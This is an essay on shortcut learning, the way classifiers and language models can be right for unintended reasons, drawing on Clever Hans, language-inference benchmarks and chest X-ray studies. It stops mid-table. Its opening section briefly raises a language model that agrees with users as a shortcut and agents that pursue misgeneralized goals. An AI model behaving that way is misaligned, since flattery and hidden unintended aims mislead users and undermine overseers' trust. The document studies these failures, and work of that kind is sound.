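# What documented classifier shortcuts imply for how often aligned-looking behavior has unintended causes

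## What a shortcut is, and what it takes to infer a rate from known cases

In machine learning, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in a model's training and test data but is not the property the designers meant the model to use. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into categories, takes a shortcut if it recognizes cows by the pasture they usually stand on. Researchers have found shortcuts in many image and text classifiers. Some writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their designers intend, suspect that language models may behave well for similarly unintended reasons.

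The best-known example of a shortcut comes from a horse called Clever Hans, whom Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to sums, calendar questions and spelling exercises with his hoof. In September 1904, thirteen men, including a circus manager, examined the act and found no tricks. Strangers could question Hans while von Osten was away and still get right answers, which made a secret code between master and horse look unlikely.

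In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Pfungst (1911) describes how he solved the puzzle. He first varied what the questioner knew by showing the horse cards with numerals on them, sometimes so that nobody present could see the number. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it and in 8% of 49 tests when the questioner did not. For sums, he got 29 of 31 right when the questioner knew the answer and 3 of 31 when the questioner did not. Pfungst then fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans got 89% of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 6% of 35 when he could not. He was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without noticing as the taps reached the right number. Pfungst could steer the horse's answers by making the same movement on purpose.

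Arithmetic was the intended cause here, meaning the property or reason that the designers (in this case von Osten) meant to produce the good output. The head jerk was the shortcut. Hans had acquired a disposition to stop tapping when the questioner's head went up. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, including conditions not yet met. As long as every questioner knew the sum, this disposition produced the same taps as arithmetic would have. The hidden cards created a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later given, and the shortcut no longer produced the same taps as arithmetic. The cards also provided a good counterfactual test, which changes one property of the input, holds the others fixed, and checks whether the output changes as it should. Here the cards changed what the questioner knew,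 which should not affect the answers of a horse that can add.

Such tests are easy to get wrong. With an earlier, smaller pair of blinders, Pfungst often could not tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. Hans was right in 24% of the 25 tests where the questioner was certainly hidden, and in 72% of the 39 doubtful ones. Anyone who counted the doubtful tests as hidden would have found Hans right about half the time and concluded that he did not need to see anybody. Several observers made this mistake.

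### Why a correct output does not reveal its cause

The definition that later surveys build on comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. For them a shortcut is a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks and fails under more demanding conditions, and a shortcut feature is the cue that such a rule picks up. (The plain word now often covers both.)

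Their toy example is a small neural network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Test images from the same source follow the same patterns, so all three rules pass. The network had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the shapes around. Nothing in the training data indicated that shape was the intended rule. A convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut, because it processes image patches the same way wherever they appear, so the data alone do not determine which rule a model learns.

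The general point is a matter of arithmetic. A model's accuracy on $n$ test items is

$$\text{acc}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i],$$

the share of inputs $x_i$ on which its output equals the label $y_i$. Only outputs enter the formula. If two rules agree on every test item they get the same score, and if they disagree on 1% of the items their scores differ by at most one percentage point. A larger test set from the same source will not help much if the cue and the intended property go together throughout it.

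This also happens outside toy examples. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) retrained production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health-record prediction, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training). The retrained models scored equally well on held-out data from the training domain, but in every application they behaved differently from one another on stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe for one property. So a high score is poor evidence of whether a model uses the intended property or a shortcut. Even a good score on shifted data is not conclusive, because, as *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out, a model can do well there by accident.

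Geirhos and colleagues suggest a default rule borrowed from animal psychology, Morgan's Canon, under which researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning would explain the result just as well. This seems a sensible way to assign the burden of proof, but it can't be used to count shortcuts, because applying it to every unexamined success would classify them all as shortcuts without examining any.

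### From known cases to a rate

The simplest form of the inference is that because classifiers often turned out to be right for unintended reasons, a language model that behaves well may often do so for unintended reasons too. Such reasons are easy to think of. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, mention "agree with the user" as a heuristic that lowers a language model's training loss and causes errors later. When the user is right, agreeing looks the same as telling the truth.

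Whether the inference goes through depends on the answers to five separate questions:

1. Is a shortcut available in the data?
2. Does the trained model exploit it?
3. How much of the good performance depends on it?
4. Do the audited cases represent the unaudited ones?
5. Does what holds for a classifier's features hold for a language model's dispositions?

An available shortcut is one that is present in a dataset, whether or not any given model uses it. A simple way to look for one is a partial-input baseline, which gives a model only part of the input, such as the answer options without the question, and tests whether it still performs well. An exploited shortcut is one that a particular trained model relies on, and the evidence for it is that changing the cue changes the model's outputs. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same distinction,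 but calls the pattern in the data a spurious correlation and uses "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on that pattern. Its running example is a classifier that is meant to tell waterbirds from landbirds by the bird's appearance but can often get the right answer by checking for water in the background. If the designers had wanted to sort the birds by habitat, the water would be the intended feature and the bird's appearance the spurious one. Calling a cue a shortcut therefore requires first specifying the intended cause, which is easy for birds but may be harder for honesty or harmlessness.

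A shortcut rate is hard to interpret without knowing which definition of "shortcut" it uses, and researchers have not settled on one. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, list dataset bias, group robustness and simplicity bias among the names for the problem. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, still find no unified formal definition. Some researchers call a feature a shortcut if it fails under distribution shift, some if its link to the label is non-causal, and some if tiny adversarial changes to the input break it. Li and colleagues define shortcuts by comparing features in pairs. They prove that if a task has a fully correct feature to compare with, any classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has at least one shortcut feature. Under their definition, the rate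 among such classifiers is therefore 100% before anyone runs a test.

The example of the cow on the pasture shows that a cue can be available without there being good evidence that a classifier exploits it. It comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which printed three photographs of cattle with the labels a commercial image-recognition service gave them. The service labeled cattle on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For both photographs of cattle by the sea, "cow" was missing from the top five labels, though "mammal" was among them for one. The three photographs differ in much besides the grass, so they illustrate the shortcut without isolating the cue.

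Beery and colleagues measured how well a classifier labeled pictures from camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. It mislabeled 19.06% of the images from sites it had trained on and 41.04% of those from new sites. When the pictures were cropped to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, so the rate at new sites was still more than double. Familiar surroundings clearly helped, but the classifier was right on about 59% of the uncropped images from new sites, whereas Hans fell from 98% to 8%. Both cases count as failures under shift, though Hans lost a much larger share of his good performance.

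That share can differ from one output to the next within a single model. Matton and colleagues have an auxiliary model rewrite a text so that only the cue changes, and then compare the language model's predictions on the two versions. Under their assumptions, chiefly that the cue and the relevant content are independent once the label is fixed, the model's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds it gives to an answer) are a sum of two terms:

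$$\text{logit}\,M(x,s) = \text{logit}\,f^*(x) + \lambda(s), \qquad \lambda(s) = \log\frac{P(s \mid Y=1)}{P(s \mid Y=0)}.$$

Here $f^*(x)$ is the probability of label 1 given only the relevant content of text $x$. The term $\lambda(s)$ is how much the cue $s$ shifts the log-odds, which depends on how much more common the cue was among training examples with label 1 than among those with label 0. As an invented example, suppose a model has to tell nurses from surgeons by their biographies, and 80% of the nurses and 20% of the surgeons in its training data were referred to as "she". Then "she" adds log 4, about 1.39, to the log-odds of "nurse", and "he" subtracts the same amount. If the content of a nurse's detailed biography supports "nurse" at 95%, the model gives 99% with "she" and 83% with "he". It uses the shortcut, but its answer is right with either pronoun. If the content of a nurse's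 vague biography supports "nurse" at only 40%, "she" raises this to 73%, and the answer is right only because of the pronoun.

All of this concerns cases that somebody has examined. An audit is a deliberate search for shortcuts in a dataset, or for unintended causes in a model, and people do not choose what to audit at random. The result can be a selection effect, a distortion in a count that arises because the cases examined or published differ from those that were not. Geirhos and colleagues say that their examples lean toward computer vision, partly because examples there are easy to visualize, and one of their criteria for a good test under distribution shift is that most current models struggle with it. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses on a limited budget, but it yields a skewed sample for estimating how common those weaknesses are.

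Finally, applying these cases to aligned-looking behavior means moving from features to dispositions. The cues in the cases so far are in the input, where a tester can crop them out or swap them. A language model's tendency to be truthful or to decline harmful requests might depend on conditions that no test has yet included, and a tester can't vary a condition they don't know about. Trained agents raise the related problem of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent pursues an aim that coincided with the intended one only in training. Such an agent stays competent in new situations, unlike the star-and-moon network, which fell to random guessing when the data shifted. Auditors can try to look inside a model instead, for instance with a probe, a simple classifier that they train on the model's internal activations to detect a property. Whether results about grass and pronouns carry over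 to dispositions is an empirical question.

### What "how often" counts

Even with all five answers, "how often" is ambiguous, because one can count datasets, models or single outputs. Suppose auditors examine ten datasets, each used to train two models, and find an available shortcut in six of them. Of the twelve models trained on those six datasets, three change their answers when the auditors change the cue. Each of the twenty models answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly, but those three models each get 240 of their 900 wrong when the cue is removed.

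| What one counts | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets with an available shortcut | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Models that exploit a shortcut | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Right answers that depend on a shortcut | 720 of 18,000 | 4% |

All three rates are correct and describe the same evidence. The rate for outputs doesn't have to be the smallest. If one of the three exploiting models handled 95% of all the questions people ask, and those questions resembled the test, about a quarter of all the right answers people got would depend on a shortcut, though the share of models that exploit one would still be 15%.

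Anyone who reports a rate for single outputs also needs to state which outputs the total includes. *When Listening Becomes Easier*, a 2026 paper on robots that follow spoken or written instructions, gives a real example.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) defines the shortcut rate as the percentage of test episodes in which the robot attempts the task suggested by a visual cue instead of the task in the instruction. The experimenters compute it over episodes outside the training distribution, such as those that pair the instruction for one task with the cue for another. In training, the cue and the instruction usually matched. Wherever they still match, a robot that follows the cue will carry out the right task and won't be counted as taking the shortcut.

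## Language inference datasets: a cue in the data and a model that uses it

In natural language inference, a model gets two sentences, a premise such as "Two dogs are running through a field" and a hypothesis. It must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The intended cause of a right answer is the relation between the two sentences, so a classifier that never sees the premise should do little better than always guessing the most common label. Researchers can easily test this with a partial-input baseline, in which they train a classifier on the hypotheses alone and compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label.

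Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, ran this test on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which had been out for about three years, and its successor, MultiNLI (MNLI). For both datasets, crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. SNLI's premises are photo captions, while MNLI's come from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources. A simple text classifier that saw only the hypotheses labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have been right for 34.3%. On MNLI's two test sets, the classifier got 53.9% and 52.3% right, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

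The cues came from the workers' habits. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Negation is a quick way to contradict a caption, so words like "nobody", "no" and "never" became signs of contradiction. So did "sleeping", since a sleeping person is not doing whatever the caption describes, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. For neutral hypotheses, workers tended to add a purpose or a detail (the woman sells sticks "to help provide for her family"). For entailed ones, they replaced specific words with vaguer ones. The instructions may have encouraged this. Their sample entailment for the two dogs in the field was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" ended up among the words most typical of entailment in SNLI.

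No single word helps a classifier much, because even the most predictive words are fairly rare, but many cues together help more. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) collected short patterns that mostly occur with one label. For example, 85.2% of the hypotheses that mention "video games" are contradictions. A classifier that used only such patterns reached 64.4% accuracy on SNLI, close to what Gururangan and colleagues got from whole hypotheses.

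### Six datasets out of ten

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets and reported all ten results, including the four where the model did no better than always guessing the most common label. The hypothesis alone therefore helped predict the label in six of the ten. That rate is more useful for estimating how common such flaws are than a flaw in one famous dataset or a larger collection of known failures.

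They sorted the datasets by how they were built. In "elicited" datasets, people wrote a hypothesis to fit a given label. In "judged" datasets, a program or a rule produced the pairs and people then labeled them. "Recast" datasets were converted more or less automatically from data for another language task. The table lists the smallest dataset first.

| Dataset | How built | Labeled pairs | Hypothesis only | Most common label | Gain (points) |
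|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | Recast | 3,400 | 49.95% | 49.95% | 0 |
| ADD-1 | Judged | 5,000 | 85.27% | 85.27% | 0 |
| SICK | Judged | 10,000 | 56.87% | 56.87% | 0 |
| MPE | Judged | 10,000 | 42.40% | 42.40% | 0 |
| SciTail | Judged | 25,000 | 66.56% | 60.04% | 6.52 |
| JOCI | Judged | 30,000 | 62.61% | 57.26% | 5.35 |
| SPR | Recast | 150,000 | 86.57% | 65.44% | 21.13 |
| FN+ | Recast | 150,000 | 61.11% | 57.48% | 3.63 |
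| MNLI | Elicited | 425,000 | 55.52% | 35.45% | 20.07 |
| SNLI | Elicited | 550,000 | 69.00% | 34.28% | 34.72 |

(The sizes are rounded. The MNLI figures are for one of its two development sets, because its test labels were not public, and the other set gave nearly the same result.)

Both elicited datasets have a cue in the hypothesis, as do two of the three recast datasets and two of the five judged ones. Poliak and colleagues saw no general trend by method of construction, though one would be hard to establish with only two elicited datasets. There is still good reason to expect cues from elicitation, because a worker who knows the label before writing the sentence can let it shape the wording. This can't happen when the sentence exists before anyone labels it.

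Other methods can also leave cues. Each hypothesis in FN+ is the premise with a word replaced, and a bad replacement often produced an ungrammatical sentence labeled "not entailed", such as "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues found that 88% of 50 hypotheses their model had correctly classified as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 it had correctly classified as not entailed. The model seems to have been detecting bad grammar.

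Whether a dataset shows a gain is more closely related to its size than to how it was built. The four with no gain are the four smallest, at 10,000 pairs or fewer, and the other six all have at least 25,000. On the four smallest, the model gave every item the most common label, as one might expect from a neural network that had too few examples to learn anything. So a gain of zero could mean that the hypotheses contain no cue, or that this model couldn't find one.

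For DPR, the second explanation is very likely. Its premises are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "People raise dogs because they are obedient", and each hypothesis replaces the pronoun with one of the two nouns. Anyone who reads "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient" can tell it is the right version without seeing the premise. The hypothesis contains the information, but the 2018 model couldn't use it. SICK is doubtful too, since Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which features such as negation and word overlap predicted its labels well.

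The zero for MPE is more convincing, because Poliak and colleagues also counted how often each word occurs with each label:

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}.$$

In the SNLI hypotheses counted, "Nobody" occurs 52 times, always in a contradiction, and 88% of the 108 hypotheses with "sleeping" are contradictions. In MPE, the most frequent words that hint at a label are "sitting" and "woman", but only 51% of the hypotheses with "sitting" and 55% of those with "woman" are contradictions.

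It is also debatable which datasets belong among the six. SPR's hypotheses describe the participants in an event, such as "Experts were sentient" (true) and "The campaign was sentient" (false). A model can label these correctly using general knowledge of what experts and campaigns are. Poliak and colleagues distinguish this kind of bias from careless wording habits, and whether it counts as a shortcut depends on whether the designers wanted models to use general knowledge. DPR raises the same issue, because a stronger model would probably beat the majority guess there by using general knowledge, such as facts about dogs.

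The hypothesis therefore contained something useful to one model from 2018 in six of the ten datasets. Excluding general knowledge would lower that share, and a better model could raise it. It is still the best figure of its kind among these studies, and it suggests that available shortcuts were common but not universal in language inference data.

### Newer datasets

The problem also appears when language models write the hypotheses instead of crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral the instructions that SNLI's workers had received, and had them write hypotheses for a portion of the same captions. Hypothesis-only classifiers reached between 86% and 96% accuracy on the generated datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. A simple classifier with only ten words as features got above 60% on each generated dataset.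 The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's version, usually to contradict what the people in the caption were doing.

Bad labels don't explain this. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's, but GPT-4's pairs were repetitive. A classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses did better on GPT-4's (88%) than on SNLI's own, so some of the cues match the human ones. This supports the idea that the instructions matter as well as the writers. It also means that "hypothesis-only" flaws can enter data that people now produce in bulk with language models, at least if nobody filters it.

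Test items can be designed to remove much of the cue. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) describes two new sets of test items, one in the style of MNLI and one meant to be free of its cues. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI scored 54.3% on MNLI itself, 65.5% on the MNLI-style items and 41.9% on the cue-free ones. Negation words appear in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of the cue-free ones. If the three labels are equally common, 41.9% is still above chance, so some weaker cues may remain.

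*SEA-NLI* (2026) introduces an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures. Given only the hypothesis, two language models with 27 billion parameters each had F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) between 21% and 29%, where random guessing would give 33.3%. With the premise, they scored between 76% and 88%. The paper treats the low scores as a sign that the data are robust against simple cues. That may be right, but a model with no premise might reasonably answer "neutral" nearly every time, which would also score below random guessing. A classifier trained on a large sample of the dataset's own hypotheses would be a better check.

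### From an available cue to an exploited one

A hypothesis-only classifier receives only the hypothesis, so its score can't show whether a model given both sentences exploits the cue. Gururangan and colleagues were confident that such models do. They took their results, together with other findings, as strong evidence that models will exploit shortcuts wherever they exist.

"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" tested three leading models, which saw both sentences, on easy and hard items. An item counted as easy if a classifier that saw only the hypothesis had labeled it correctly, and as hard if it had not. The best model got 93.4% of the easy SNLI items right and 72.7% of the hard ones. The paper concluded that such models owe most of their success to the easy items and rely heavily on the cues in the hypotheses.

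This overstates the evidence. Easy items supplied about 72% of the best model's right answers, but they also made up 67% of the test. A model that did only what the hypothesis-only classifier did would have got every hard item wrong. The best model got 72.7% of them right, so it must have used something else for many of them, most likely the premise. Its accuracy was about 21 points lower on hard items than on easy ones. The cues might explain that gap, but hard items could also be harder for other reasons.

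Results from Liu and colleagues help separate these explanations. They compared SNLI test items in which every cue pattern points to the right label with items in which every pattern points to a wrong one. InferSent, an older neural model, labeled 97.2% of the first group correctly and 58.9% of the second. RoBERTa, a stronger model pretrained on a large amount of general text, scored 98.9% and 75.8%. They also retrained InferSent on 43.8% of the training data, once after removing pairs that contained strong cues and once after removing the same number of pairs at random. The accuracy gap between the groups was 40.9 points after random removal and 24.9 points after cue removal, so the training cues caused part of the gap. The rest could come from weaker cues or from the difficulty of the items.

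#### Word overlap

Some shortcuts depend on both sentences, so a partial-input baseline can't find them. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise. This rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one if the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words.

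They built a test set called HANS, with 30,000 pairs generated from sentence templates. It covers this rule and two narrower versions of it, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit of it. The rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. Four models trained on MNLI got nearly all of the first half right but mostly scored below 10% on the second half, where chance is 50%. BERT, then the state of the art, scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", but 39% on another type of pair.

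The awkwardness of the sentences does not explain why the models' errors were almost all on non-entailment examples, as the overlap rule predicts. Crowd workers got 76% of a sample right, and they did about equally well whether the answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

This is good evidence of exploitation, and it is consistent with the training data. MNLI's training set contains 2,158 pairs in which the overlap rule gives the right answer and 261 in which it doesn't. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise only, so a model could handle them with a second crude rule and keep the overlap rule.

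The 2,158 pairs are about 0.5% of the 392,702 training examples. If the test data are similar, the strict rule can account for only about half a percentage point of a model's accuracy on MNLI, however many errors it causes on HANS. A looser tendency to favor "entailment" when many words match could account for much more, but HANS doesn't measure how much.

Retraining supports the same conclusion. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set, and most of the models then did very well on HANS. BERT's accuracy on MNLI went from 84.1% to 84.4%, so it didn't need the overlap rule to reach its original score. But when the added data left out one type of passive sentence, BERT scored 0% on that type.

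#### Edited premises

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, used a counterfactual test to check whether models rely on cues in the hypothesis. They chose items that a simple model had labeled correctly, in most cases presumably with the help of such cues. They then rewrote each premise by hand so that the correct label changed, but kept the hypothesis the same. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", the original premise put the girl in a lush green field (contradiction), and the edited premise put her in the Sahara (entailment). A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would give both versions the same label.

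RoBERTa, trained on SNLI with both sentences, mostly switched to the new answer when an item was edited to change its label. The 300 edited SNLI items include 50 for each of the six possible label changes. The model's accuracy was between 76% and 90% on five of the six, but 42% on items changed from neutral to entailment. Its average was about 73%, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. On 300 more items from a related task, it scored about 75%.

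The paper's title is too strong for these numbers. RoBERTa used the premise most of the time, but it lost about 18 points on the edited SNLI items, and the 42% is what one would expect if the added details typical of neutral hypotheses sometimes outweighed the premise. Some of these edits may also be less clear, because it is difficult to write a premise that supports every such detail. Srikanth and Rudinger state more carefully that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning sign but does not prove that a full-input model ignores the rest of the input.

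*Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) reports a later experiment that replaced every premise with "Something is happening". RoBERTa was then 23.3 points more accurate on the easy SNLI items than on the hard ones, so it had learned the cues and would use them when the premise didn't help. This is compatible with the results from the edited premises, because the cue, like the pronoun in the nurse's biography, can influence an answer without determining it.

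### Swapping the premise on ten datasets

Editing premises by hand limits a study to a few hundred items. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea and applied it to ten datasets in four tasks: language inference, detecting paraphrases, answering questions about a passage, and reasoning about images. For language inference, their counterfactual attentiveness test works as follows:

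1. Run the model on ordinary pairs and keep the ones that it labels entailment or contradiction.
2. Keep each hypothesis, but replace its premise with one from another pair, chosen at random. "The other men were shuffled around" might now follow "The dog barked".
3. Run the model again. Two unrelated sentences should get the label neutral, so a model that uses the premise should change its answer.
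4. Repeat this with five random premises for each hypothesis and record how often the answer changes.

If $S$ is the set of pairs kept in step 1, $p_i$ and $h_i$ are the premise and hypothesis of pair $i$, and $p_i'$ is a random premise, the score for one round of swaps is

$$A = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\mathbf{1}\big[M(p_i', h_i) \neq M(p_i, h_i)\big].$$

The other tasks have their own default answers, such as "no answer" for a question about an unrelated passage. For each dataset, Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swapped items by hand and found that the answer should change in 92% to 100% of them.

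On MNLI, twelve fine-tuned models (models given further training on that dataset alone) changed their answers in only 46.9% to 81.8% of cases. In the other cases, the hypothesis was enough to keep the model's answer at "entailment" or "contradiction" even though the two sentences were unrelated. On RTE, a smaller inference dataset with a much weaker hypothesis-only baseline, answers changed in 97.0% to 100% of cases.

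The partial-input baseline for SQuAD2.0, a dataset of questions about passages, was very strong, at 98.5% for the best model. Yet models that saw the whole input changed their answers in 97.6% to 99.5% of cases. Elazar and colleagues conclude that a weak partial-input baseline goes with models that attend to the whole input, while a strong one is a poor guide to how models behave.

The 98.5% is puzzling because the answer to a SQuAD2.0 question is usually a phrase in the passage, which the baseline was supposed to work without. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the models used prior knowledge and grammar, but it's hard to see how this could work so well. The conclusion doesn't depend on SQuAD2.0, though. Flan-T5-XL, a model trained to follow instructions on 1,836 tasks, changed its answers on MNLI in 98.9% of cases when prompted without examples. Several teams have found cues in MNLI's hypotheses,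 but this model largely didn't rely on them.

Prompting also produced the opposite result. GPT-3 changed its answers on MNLI in 92.9% of cases with no examples in the prompt, 66.0% with one example of each label, and 62.0% with three of each, while its accuracy on the ordinary test rose. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorized the benchmark, but this alone would not explain why the same model did so well without examples. Whatever the reason, a small change in the prompt shifted one model on one dataset from mostly using the premise to often ignoring it. An estimate of how many models exploit a cue would therefore have to specify how people use the models.

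#### What the scores leave out

The share of right answers that depend on the cue could be lower or higher than the share that survived the swap, so the MNLI scores don't show that between 18% and 53% of these models' answers have an unintended cause. When a model keeps its answer after the swap, this shows only that the hypothesis was sufficient for that answer. The original premise may have been sufficient too, in which case the model would have been right without the cue. Other answers may need both the cue and some information from the premise. These change after the swap and are counted as attentive, even though they depend on the cue.

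Retraining again suggests that the models could do without the shortcut. Elazar and colleagues added randomly swapped pairs, labeled neutral, to the training data. The share of cases in which T5-large changed its answer after a swap rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy on MNLI was 89.3% before and after. This doesn't show how the original model got each answer, but it does show that the model could reach the same score without ignoring premises. The repair was less successful for GPT-3. Adding swapped pairs to the prompt raised the share of changed answers from 66.2% to 76.7% but lowered accuracy from 77.4% to 66.4%.

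Elazar and colleagues also point out that a model can pass their test by using word overlap. A random premise rarely shares many words with the hypothesis, so a model that answers "entailment" when the words match will change its answer when the premise is swapped, and will appear to be using the premise as intended. The same model would fail HANS. Passing the test rules out one shortcut, ignoring the premise, but a high score is not evidence that the model understands the sentences.

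The test also skips every item that a model originally labeled neutral. Elazar and colleagues left out SNLI, which had the largest gain in Poliak and colleagues' table, because neutral was the right label for only 70% of a sample of 50 swapped pairs. SNLI's photo captions are so alike that two random ones often seem to describe the same person.

Nearly all of this evidence that models exploit the cues concerns models from 2023 or earlier, most of which were trained on a single task with a single dataset. It is therefore not direct evidence about today's leading language models. The newer hypothesis-only results show that the cues are still available, but they don't test whether a current model relies on them when it also has the premise.

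### A reinforcement-learning corpus

A more recent attempt to test both steps concerns data for training language models to reason. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model produces answers and a program rewards the ones that match a known solution, so training requires many questions with checkable answers. GooseReason-0.7M contains about 700,000 of them, each made by cutting a passage out of a real document and having a language model write plausible wrong replacements. Because the right option is always the original text and the wrong ones are always synthetic, a model might learn to pick whatever looks original.

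In *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, Xin (2026) first tested whether surface features distinguish original passages from synthetic ones. She trained a classifier on five statistics that don't involve the meaning of the text, such as the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen original passage above a randomly chosen synthetic one, was 0.562, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was about 0.58 for mathematics and general science and 0.416 for code. In the ten code items that Xin read, each wrong option was the right one with a single small change, such as a "<" turned into a ">". By these measures, part of the data contained a faint cue.

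To see whether training would exploit it, Xin made a control version of the corpus in which a model had rewritten right and wrong options alike. She trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on the original data and another on the control data. Both then answered fully rewritten questions, and the same questions with one wrong option put back in its unrewritten form. The exploitation gap is the accuracy lost between the two:

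$$\text{gap} = \text{acc}_{\text{rewritten}} - \text{acc}_{\text{one wrong option restored}}.$$

If training on the original data had taught the model to use the cue, the model's gap should have been larger than the control's. It was smaller, at 0.021 compared with 0.027.

This is weak evidence that the model ignored an available cue. Training lasted only 60 steps, with one random seed for each version, so we can't tell how much the gaps would vary from run to run. The test had 900 questions, so the two gaps correspond to about 19 and 24 questions. Accuracy was also close to chance, which is 25% with four options, so the models had barely learned the task and we can't infer much about how they would solve it. The model trained on the original data got 28.3% of the unaltered questions right and 21.2% of the rewritten ones.

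The choice of test option raises another doubt, because a language model originally wrote the restored, unrewritten wrong option. A learned preference for original human text would not lead a model to choose that option, and might lead the model to avoid it. Xin acknowledges the small scale and says that longer training might still produce a shortcut. A more informative test would train the model until its accuracy on ordinary questions was well above chance, then offer real human text as a wrong answer.

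## Chest X-rays and ImageNet: how the choice of what to audit affects the count

Poliak and colleagues reported results for every language inference dataset they tested, flawed or not. Most of the well-known shortcuts, by contrast, were found because somebody had a reason to doubt a particular model and looked into it. Such cases can be excellent evidence that one model exploits a shortcut, but they're a poor basis for estimating how common shortcuts are.

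### Pneumonia and COVID-19 on chest X-rays

By 2018 many groups were training neural networks to read X-rays, but Zech, Badgeley and colleagues knew of no study that had tested such a network at hospitals that had not supplied its training data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), they chose pneumonia because it is common and clinically important, and was already a popular target. They rebuilt a well-known network and used 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana.

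Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but only 1.2% of the NIH ones and 1.0% of the Indiana ones, so anyone who knew which hospital an X-ray came from could make a good guess about whether it showed pneumonia. Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, here the chance that a model ranks an X-ray with pneumonia above one without. On the combined NIH and Mount Sinai test images, ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUROC of 0.861.

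The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the same images and 0.815 in Indiana. Within each hospital it scored lower, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 for NIH alone. The combined score can be higher than both because AUROC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without, and the combined test includes pairs from different hospitals. The pneumonia rates imply that nearly three-quarters of its pairs consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without. A network can rank these pairs correctly by recognizing the hospital, without using the lungs.

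Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the team built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

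| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
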